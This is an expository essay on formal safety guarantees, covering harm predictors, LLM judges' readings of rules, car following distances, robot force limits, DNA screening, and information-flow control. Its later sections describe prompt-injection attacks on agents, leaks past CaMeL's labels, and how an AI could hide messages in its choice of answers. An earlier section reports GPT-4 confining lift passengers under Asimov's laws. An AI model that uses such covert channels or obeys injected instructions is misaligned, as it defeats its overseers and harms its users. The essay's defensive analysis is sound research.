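Training might still produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would, over the whole deployment, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding everything. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

**P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R**

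The definition of R groups the possible starting Predictors for training by *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from Pₙ. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Training therefore can't raise the dangerous share of any group above C · R. The overall probability is a weighted average of those shares, so it can't exceed C · R either.

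The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this without proving it. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so training doesn't favour dangerous answers. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, causing severe mental harm to one user might take 100 wrongly approved chatbot messages, and harming 100 users might take 10,000. If one Predictor in 100 makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

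But a single misunderstood word can produce all the errors at once. If the Predictor takes "severe mental harm" to mean only harm that puts somebody in hospital, that one mistake may lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misreading could be dangerous, but they think it would be rare because it would clash with paraphrases and with what other sentences imply. The illustration does not support the claim that misreadings would be rare, because it counts separate errors and a misreading is only one error.

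The misreading would be worse if it were in Pₙ itself, because the definition of "dangerous" uses Pₙ's probability of H. A Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly could then count as safe while making thousands of users miserable. Bengio and colleagues say that the guarantee is relative to Pₙ and doesn't settle whether Pₙ captures the relevant hazards. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, deliberate misuse and adversarial queries. People still have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing one that withstands optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

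### Does the evidence fix the meaning?

The shared-concepts assumption now applies to the Predictor, which has to connect the word "harm" with the states of the world that people would call harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly state a version of this assumption: with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the evidence does.

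Their reason is that all the evidence together constrains what a sentence can mean. A sentence such as "the worker is injured" appears in accident reports, translations, denials and doctors' letters, and it must be consistent with measurements and with its own implications. A Predictor that gave the sentence an odd meaning would have to be more complicated to explain all this, so training should favour the ordinary meaning.

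This is convincing for "the worker broke her arm", because X-rays and sick notes are both evidence about it, but less convincing when the evidence fits two meanings equally well. In an example from the 2024 paper, one theory is that the label "harm" appears in the data when harm has occurred, and another is that it appears when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. If the recording ever fails, the wrong theory will fit the data better. A sufficiently cautious committee would include both theories, and if the right one counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could avoid tampering.

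Because "harm" is vague, even a perfect model of English would include several usages of the word. The evidence can show how common each usage is, but it may not show which one the engineer meant. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument for accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false. They would record "Red is the best color" only as somebody's preference. The claim that the robot harmed a worker by startling her may be closer to the claim about red than to a factual claim, such as that it rained in Montreal.

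Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the Predictor with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests could expose a Predictor that interprets "harm" differently in English and French, but not one whose interpretation leaves out fright in every language.

Worden (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *AI and World Models*, arguing that language models have no stable representation of common ground, the shared understanding of the physical, social and mental worlds that conversation relies on. The paper reports no measurements, but several groups have tested how consistently models apply a written rule.

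### How differently readers apply one rule

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. For instance, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The answers from twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

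Three models, each given the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, then judged whether 5,000 of the answers complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 approved the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule about factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

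If there is one intended reading, at least one judge is wrong whenever two disagree. A disagreement rate of 32.5 per cent therefore means that the less accurate judge is wrong in at least 16 per cent of cases. These requests were deliberately difficult, so the rate for ordinary ones could be much lower.

But vague rules are hard to apply consistently even to ordinary conversations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent.

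He and colleagues also describe a test in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, but later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. The law can be read this way, but few passengers would want it to be.

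Courts have principles for reading statutes, and He and colleagues found that giving the models such a principle usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. But telling the models to read a rule narrowly can make them more consistent even if the rule's author meant it broadly. The panel could also supply the weights for a calculation like the one about overtaking, with each model's verdict standing for one reading, but a reading that none of the five models adopts would have no weight.

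A longer definition can make models apply a concept more consistently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of categories such as harassment with documents that settle many borderline cases. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 24 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long document, they disagreed in one. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold.

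People found the long documents harder to apply. On a separate set of 392 test conversations, three annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, while three models that read the same text disagreed in 8.4%. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often filed a conversation under one category when several applied, or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules.

High agreement can be misleading when most cases are easy. In *VIAS* (2026), two models agreed on 87.6 per cent of 41,376 judgments about whether answers followed stated values. Given how often each model gave each verdict, the models would have agreed on about 73 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54. Agreement also depends on how concrete the question is. In *WHBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used the same rubric to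 grade answers about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They gave the same grade 51.6 per cent of the time, but agreed on whether an answer had followed instructions 85.7 per cent of the time.

The results by Berlin and Swanda suggest that much of the disagreement comes from gaps in the text rather than incompatible concepts in the models. But people had to decide how to fill those gaps, so each improvement moved the specification from level 2 towards a handwritten definition. In most of the remaining disagreements, each model cited a real but different provision of the document. Models that agree closely may also share a mistake. For example, if they all leave fright out of "harm", they will all let the robot overtake.

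## Safety stated in physical quantities

An engineer can leave the word "harm" out of the specification and write a rule about distances, speeds, forces or energies, as Mitsch and colleagues did for their robots. Good instruments give consistent measurements of quantities such as the distance between two cars, whereas two language models may give different answers about whether a plan would harm somebody. Someone still has to choose the numbers and give a reason for thinking that they protect people.

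### The distance to the car in front

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, developed a well-known set of rules of this kind for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted proofs because road tests would take too long. Showing that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours would require driving it about 30 billion miles, and starting again after every software change.

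The simplest RSS rule covers a car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating. Suppose both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes up to ρ = 1 second to respond, accelerates at up to a = 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at b = 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than B = 8 m/s².

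1. In the response time, the rear car covers vᵣρ = 20 metres at its present speed vᵣ.
2. Accelerating adds ½aρ² = 1.5 metres and raises its speed to 23 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes another (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b = 66.1 metres.
4. The front car, which starts at speed v_f, covers v_f²/2B = 25 metres before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

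**d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B = 62.6 metres**

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for response time and 2 m/s² for acceleration, which would reduce the gap to 34 metres.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the rule in KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used.

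Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 4.6 metres. But the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the response time and by another 6.1 before the speeds match, so the cars collide unless they start at least 9.6 metres apart. The formula misses this collision because it compares only where the cars would stop, and the rear car would still stop behind the front one. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case.

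Weather is a bigger problem. If the rear car is on a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry road, the gap has to be 129 metres. Few people would want a car that always kept such a distance. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and proving a separate safe distance for each. The car may still fail to recognise which category it is in.

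### Barriers

A more general method uses *control barrier functions*, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. An engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. The controller may give only commands that satisfy

**dh/dt ≥ −α·h**

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (Ames and colleagues also allow more general functions of h on the right-hand side.) The machine can approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to do so more and more slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it can't go any further.

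For example, suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If it is d metres away and approaching at speed u, then h = d − 1 and dh/dt = −u. With α = 0.5, the rule is u ≤ 0.5(d − 1).

The robot may move at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall and up to 0.5 when it is 2 metres away, and it must stop at 1 metre. If the planner commands 3 metres per second at 5 metres, a filter can reduce this to 2, the nearest permitted speed.

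The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real robot may be in a permitted position but moving too fast to stop, like the warehouse robot half a metre from the pillar. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore distinguishes the states that people permit from a set, often smaller, in which a controller can keep the machine. People have to choose the permitted states, while the second set also depends on what the machine can physically do. For the warehouse robot with stationary obstacles, h = d − v²/2b defines such a set, where b is now the robot's full braking power. This is the same condition as in the proof by Mitsch and colleagues. Under full braking h stays constant, so the robot always has at least one permitted command.

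### Who is at fault

The proof for the two cars assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If it can brake at 10 m/s², a car following at 62.6 metres may hit it at about 23 km/h. An engineer could assume a much higher limit, but at the extreme this means treating every car in front as if it were standing still. The gap would then be 87.6 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which would settle what drivers may expect of one another.

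The idea comes from the legal *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with five common-sense rules, such as "Do not cut in recklessly" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken", and translate them into equations. They define a proper response to danger for each car, and hold a car responsible for an accident if it did not respond properly. They rejected making the rear car responsible whenever it hits the car in front, because the front car might have rolled backwards down a hill.

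*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Hasuo proves that RSS's rule for following another vehicle prevents collisions, but argues only informally that the rule satisfies the principles of responsibility, because nobody has defined those principles formally.

A machine can obey the rule without a concept of responsibility, but the rule may not match people's judgements. Suppose a driver brakes at 7 m/s² out of spite, and the car behind is too close and hits her. Her braking was within the limit, so under the rule on following distance she responded properly and the driver behind is responsible. Many people would also blame her. This doesn't affect the theorem about collisions, but a manufacturer who advertised a car as "never at fault" would be using "fault" in a special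 sense.

### How hard a robot may press

Some robots work so close to people that engineers can't rule out contact, so they limit its force and pressure instead. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization, ISO, published limits for 29 points on the body in a document called ISO/TS 15066. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists them. These are some of the values for clamping, when the robot traps part of the body:

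| Point on the body | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 65 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 140 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 220 |
| Tip of the dominant forefinger | 300 | 140 |

The limits are twice as high for a brief impact, except on the head. A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a sharp edge can hurt with very little force and a padded arm can damage deeper tissue with very little pressure. The earlier definition of an injury as a blow of more than 150 newtons would allow more than twice the force limit for the face.

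DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the experiment behind the pressure limits. Researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy people, aged 18 to 66, with steadily increasing force to find when it began to hurt. Pain thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the subjects felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications about the point at which very slight injuries begin.

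For pressure, DGUV set the limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it. A proof that a robot stays within the limits therefore doesn't show that it never hurts anyone. It is much better evidence that the robot won't injure a healthy adult, since the experiment caused only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to people who are ill.

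ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 when it revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The contact limits are now in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance rather than requirements. The standard is for workplaces where the operators are working adults and public access is restricted or excluded, so it doesn't cover a child who enters one.

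A calculation turns a force limit into a speed limit that a verifier can use. For measurement, DGUV's guide represents the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75. If a mass m moving at speed v hits a body part that can't give way, and all its energy goes into compressing the spring, then ½mv² = F²/2k, so the peak force F is v√(km). For a mass of 10 kilograms and an impact limit of 280 newtons, the robot may move at up to 0.56 metres per second near a chest but only 0.32 near a hand. Designers of a real system would also have to check the pressure.

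### The part of the argument outside the proof

Suppose a verifier proves that the robot never exceeds 0.32 metres per second near anyone's hands. The conclusion that nobody hurts a hand also depends on two parts of the bridge principle: a mechanical model in which the force at this speed stays below 280 newtons, and medical evidence that such a force doesn't injure a healthy adult's hand.

Before anyone wrote the specification, subjects in the pressure experiment judged what counted as pain, and the researchers recorded the result as a number. Anyone who doubts the number can repeat the experiment, without having to work out what a network has learned. With a trained predicate, a machine has to apply the human concept again in every new case, including cases unlike any that people labelled.

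Like a conservative predicate, a force limit may rule out some harmless contacts as well. There are still several ways for the bridge principle to fail:

- The person may be unlike the subjects, for example because she has brittle bones.
- The harm may come by another route. A push of 100 newtons won't injure most people's chests, but it could knock a worker off a ladder.
- The robot may press against the limits more often than earlier robots did, because a planner that looks for the fastest permitted plan will often choose exactly the maximum speed. This is Goodhart's law again.

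As with the pedestrian detector's mistakes, a better proof would do nothing about these failures.

KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, reported that a study had searched without success for a single physical quantity that could stand in for injury in all cases. For many kinds of strain, nobody even knew which variables were crucial. Engineers therefore need a separate bridge principle for each kind of contact, and a proof about one kind establishes nothing about the others.

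An experiment can't refute the link between following distance and responsibility in this way, because the link rests on a decision about what drivers owe one another. A regulator can measure how hard cars brake, but those measurements don't determine how much risk from unusually hard braking each driver should have to allow for.

### Which DNA is safe to make

A harder case is a machine that makes DNA to order, whose owner wants a proof that a requested sequence is harmless. Dickson thinks such proofs are infeasible because he believes that predicting how a new virus will affect people requires simulating the entire human body, down to its molecules.

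In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann replies that one would need such a simulation to predict how often a patient will cough, but not to show that a virus can't infect anyone. It would be enough to model how each protein that the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect a human. With ten viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human ones, this would take 30,000 small simulations.

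The condition doesn't mention harm, and a machine can check it without any concept of disease. If a neural network predicts the interactions, its predictions may be wrong, but scientists can compare them with laboratory measurements. The condition is also cautious. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells.

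For viruses, "no entry" strongly supports "no infection", because a virus can reproduce only inside a cell. But checking proteins in pairs could miss a virus that needs several proteins to work together. "No infection" is much weaker support for "no harm". Some snake venoms paralyse their victims by blocking receptors on the outside of muscle cells, so the gene for such a toxin could pass a test for cell entry. A plant disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone.

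Dickson is therefore right that Ammann's condition doesn't prove a sequence harmless, but Ammann is right that a useful guarantee doesn't require a simulated body. An engineer could add separate conditions for toxins and crop diseases, but would have to anticipate each hazard and have biological evidence for each condition. A rule that blocked every protein able to bind to a human cell would cover more toxins, but it would also block many medicines.

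Ammann has a more elaborate plan for letting useful sequences through. Scientists would tag every sequence that has significant potential to help something enter human cells, and develop antibodies that neutralise the resulting proteins. Synthesis machines would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works, and a monitoring system would look for the tagged ones in the environment. She says this is too hard for present technology. The plan would also make the guarantee depend on doctors getting the right antibody to patients in time, which the molecular model doesn't cover.

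### Limits built into hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a narrower guarantee, a proof that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. People would choose the pathogens, so the machine wouldn't have to predict harm. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

The synthesizer is one example of what they call *provably compliant hardware*. Others are AI chips that work only in a permitted area, stop working after a fixed time, or can be slowed down or turned off remotely. The hardware's sensors would detect tampering and erase its private keys.

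Dickson asks how anyone could know that a real machine matches the one in the proof and has no secret backdoors or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests tying a proof to a particular machine using cryptography, supported by hardware mechanisms such as the proposed flexHEG. She accepts that people would still need reason to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

She also suggests proving that a computing cluster has used no more than an agreed number of operations to train a model. A machine can count operations without any human concepts, but the count is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. As algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the bridge principle weakens every year even if nobody exceeds the limit. A restriction on where a chip works has a similar weakness, because a chip in a permitted building can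 still run a harmful program for a user on another continent.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that don't depend on its software. They would work like a circuit breaker, which cuts the power when the current is too high, whatever the cause. For instance, a robot arm could have a clutch that slips above a certain force. Young presents this as a concept still in development and doesn't report any tests.

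Such a limit would still work if the planner, the filter and the verifier all failed. But a simple clutch can't distinguish a face from a thigh, so if the robot can reach people's faces, the limit has to be 65 newtons, which is too little to lift a 7-kilogram box. A heavy arm that is already moving could also hit somebody hard despite the clutch, so the robot would need a separate limit on speed.

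Physical limits are least useful for systems that act through words, since a harmful message may be as long as a helpful one and take as much electricity to produce.

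## Safety stated as limits on information flow

Physical limits do little to restrain a system that acts through words, but an engineer can restrict what a piece of information can affect. For example, she can keep medical records off a public notice board or stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment. These rules concern only what depends on what, so a verifier can check them without a definition of harm.

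### Pairs of runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the basic property, *noninterference*. A program P satisfies it if changing the secret inputs never changes what an outsider observes:

**For all secrets s and s′ and every public input p: obs(P(s, p)) = obs(P(s′, p))**

Here obs selects the part of the program's behaviour that the outsider can observe. The theory originated at SRI, a research institute, which says the theory became a formal foundation for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

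Suppose the warehouse prints a daily rota. The day is public, and a worker's injury record is secret. This program satisfies noninterference:

```
rota = look_up(day)
pay = sick_pay(injury)
save_privately(pay)
print(rota)
```

This one doesn't:

```
rota = look_up(day)
mark = "."
if injury == "back": mark = "!"
print(rota + mark)
```

The second program never copies the record into the rota, but anyone who knows the code can tell from an exclamation mark that the worker has hurt her back.

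A run whose rota ends in a full stop doesn't look wrong, because a program that always printed a full stop would have produced the same rota and revealed nothing. The leak is the difference between this run and the one a different record would have produced. One trace is enough to show that a robot has broken the rule □¬collision, but it takes two to show that a program has broken noninterference. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of traces, rather than on each trace separately, a *hyperproperty*. According to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, one can't capture security properties "by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

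This makes over-approximation risky, although it is safe for a rule like □¬collision. Suppose the engineer's model of the rota program allows either mark to appear, whatever the record contains. In the model, the record does not affect what an outsider might see. The leaking program still fits this model because it always prints one of the two marks. A verifier can avoid this problem by requiring the model to determine everything the outsider observes.

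### Counting bits

Most useful programs reveal something. Even a login page reveals whether a guessed password was right. An engineer can therefore limit the size of leaks, measured in bits, instead of forbidding them all. An outsider who sees one of k possible outputs learns at most log₂ k bits from it.

For example, a chatbot that must choose among 8 approved answers conveys at most 3 bits each time. This limit depends only on the number of answers, not on the chatbot's capabilities or goals. Silence counts as an answer if the chatbot can choose it. Over 500 answers, the total could reach 1,500 bits, enough to send a message of about 190 characters to someone who knows the code.

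The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much the leak matters. If one worker in 100 has a back injury, an outsider starts with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each worker. A rota that shows who is injured therefore leaks only 0.08 bits per worker on average, even though it fully reveals the injury that the injured worker wanted to hide.

### A single permitted answer

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a very strict limit of this kind to guard against *steganography*, the hiding of messages in harmless-looking material. Suppose 1,024 routes through the warehouse satisfy the safety specification. An AI can convey 10 bits through its choice of route, perhaps to another AI watching the robot, and the verifier will accept any of the 1,024.

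Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. For instance, the engineer might ask for the shortest safe route, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the choice. A choice among 16 acceptable routes conveys at most 4 bits.

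No machine needs human concepts to enforce this limit, but the engineer has to ask a question with exactly one right answer, so that the AI can't send a message by choosing among right answers. Proving that no other answer is right can be much harder than checking one answer. The AI must also have no other way to send a message. A theorem usually has many proofs, so if people read a proof the AI wrote, its wording could carry a message, as could the time the AI takes to answer.

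Requiring a unique answer restricts the AI's influence, but the question can still favour unsafe answers. In the radio tag example, an AI that had to find the fastest permitted route would have no freedom to choose a harmful one deliberately, but it would still usually send the robot speeding past a worker who doesn't have her tag. Asking for the first permitted route on a randomly ordered list would be safer, because that answer is also unique but the question doesn't favour routes where the tags fail.

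### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about information flow in working software concerns seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in 2013 that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code can stop secrets from leaking between programs in separate partitions.

A policy states which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem compares two states of the computer that look the same to partition p and to every partition that may send it information, directly or through others, during the next n steps. The scheduler, which decides which partition runs, must also be in the same state in both. After n steps, p's contents are still the same in both cases, however much the other partitions differ. Murray and colleagues assume that every program running on the kernel is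 malicious and that all of them cooperate. Like the guarantee by Dalrymple and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on the internals of the programs it governs.

The work took about 51 person-months and revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object only when no references to it remain, so a partition that gives up its own reference might be able to tell whether another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring each shared object to have a spare reference that no partition can reach.

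They assume that the compiler, the hardware and some start-up code are correct. They also leave out fine-grained timing. A partition can slightly delay the next one by making a request just before its turn ends, and programs that share a processor's cache can affect each other's speed. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate such timing channels on modern commodity hardware, so engineers have to reduce the rate at which they leak information.

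### Labels in language-model agents

Harmful instructions can also reach an assistant through the text it reads. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email may obey a message telling it to forward her files to a stranger. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Filters and training make it less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, so several groups have built systems that restrict what untrusted text can affect.

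Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models, an idea from Simon Willison. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "fetch the meeting notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie". An interpreter runs this program and passes the notes to a second model, which has no access to tools. The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy then checks the labels before every tool call.

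The planning model never reads the notes, so an instruction hidden in them cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still influence which planned steps happen. For example, if the plan is to accept an invitation when the sender sounds friendly and decline it otherwise, the sender can affect the choice.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by who may read it and whether it is trusted, and applies those labels to anything derived from the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in named variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading their contents. One policy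 permits actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted text influenced them. Another permits sending a message only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none once they enforced the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

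| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Messaging | 93 | 20 | 48 |

These policies make some failures unavoidable. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Other failures come from the model's mistakes with variables, which are less common with stronger models. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

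FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. If an assistant emails a specialist only when a patient's test is positive, anyone who sees that the email went out learns the result, even if the text contains nothing private. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues think that a rule against them would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then do almost nothing an outsider might notice.

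### Gaps in the tracking

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that information could escape CaMeL's labels too. Suppose a program sets a public variable "rich" to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the customer's balance is below some threshold. CaMeL tracks only the code that executes in a given run. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though "yes" now reveals that the balance isn't below the threshold.

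CaMeL also leaks information by trying again when a plan fails. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, such as whether an account balance is above some threshold. A single bit would matter little, but an attacker who could choose a new threshold for each attempt could halve the range of possible balances every time and find a balance of up to a million dollars, to the nearest dollar, in 20 attempts.

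Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running, and a computer checked the proof. Because language models answer partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an outsider might see. It doesn't cover what the outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it rules out only the flows that the labels forbid.

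Data can also lose its labels when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which every agent used CaMeL. One agent fetched a list of job applicants that contained a hidden instruction, and a second put a summary of the list into its request to a third. The third treated the whole request as trusted, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and never with the fix.

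Without protection, the attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 only 1.5 per cent of the time and never on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark hardly shows a benefit for these models. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. CaMeL seems to reduce performance less as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered their success rate by less than one further point. *SPA* (2026) extends the tracking over time, so that a document an agent saved last week keeps its labels when the agent uses it today.

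### Who writes the labels

None of these systems needs a concept of privacy or trust, because people supply the labels and the policies. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, lists determining "the security needs of a given community" as the first stage of the method, before anyone writes a formal requirement. The seL4 proof likewise takes the system's access rules as given and derives the permitted flows from them, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*. If an administrator puts the injury records in a partition that may send information to the notice board, the kernel will follow the policy and let them through.

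Labeling data by its source is fairly easy. Costa and colleagues treated the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers, and marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it. Outside a benchmark, future attacks are unknown, so an engineer would have to mark far more data as untrusted, and the agent could do less as a result. The engineer might use a language model to decide which documents are private or which sentences are instructions, but the guarantee would then depend on that model's concepts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that patient attackers can always find a way around a component that is right only most of the time.

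People also have to decide which secrets the system may release. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests by saying when its user is free. The user wants this, but noninterference forbids it because her calendar is private. The usual solution is *declassification*, in which somebody writes a list of permitted releases for each task.

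Dongol proposes comparing the assistant with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The assistant counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary one. If an email tricks the assistant into revealing the calendar, the assistant still passes, because a genuine request for a meeting would have revealed it too. If an email gets it to reveal a password reset code, it fails. The plan determines which information may be released, so nobody has to write a separate list, but the planner must have understood what the user wanted. If it wrongly planned to send the reset code to everyone, the imaginary assistant would send it as well, and the real one would pass.

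Whether the assistant counts as secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply. An injected instruction makes the assistant try to send a private value, and the monitor allows this only if the value matches the approved text. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match. The assistant is therefore secure against an attacker who sees only the messages and their order, but not against one who can also measure when they arrive.

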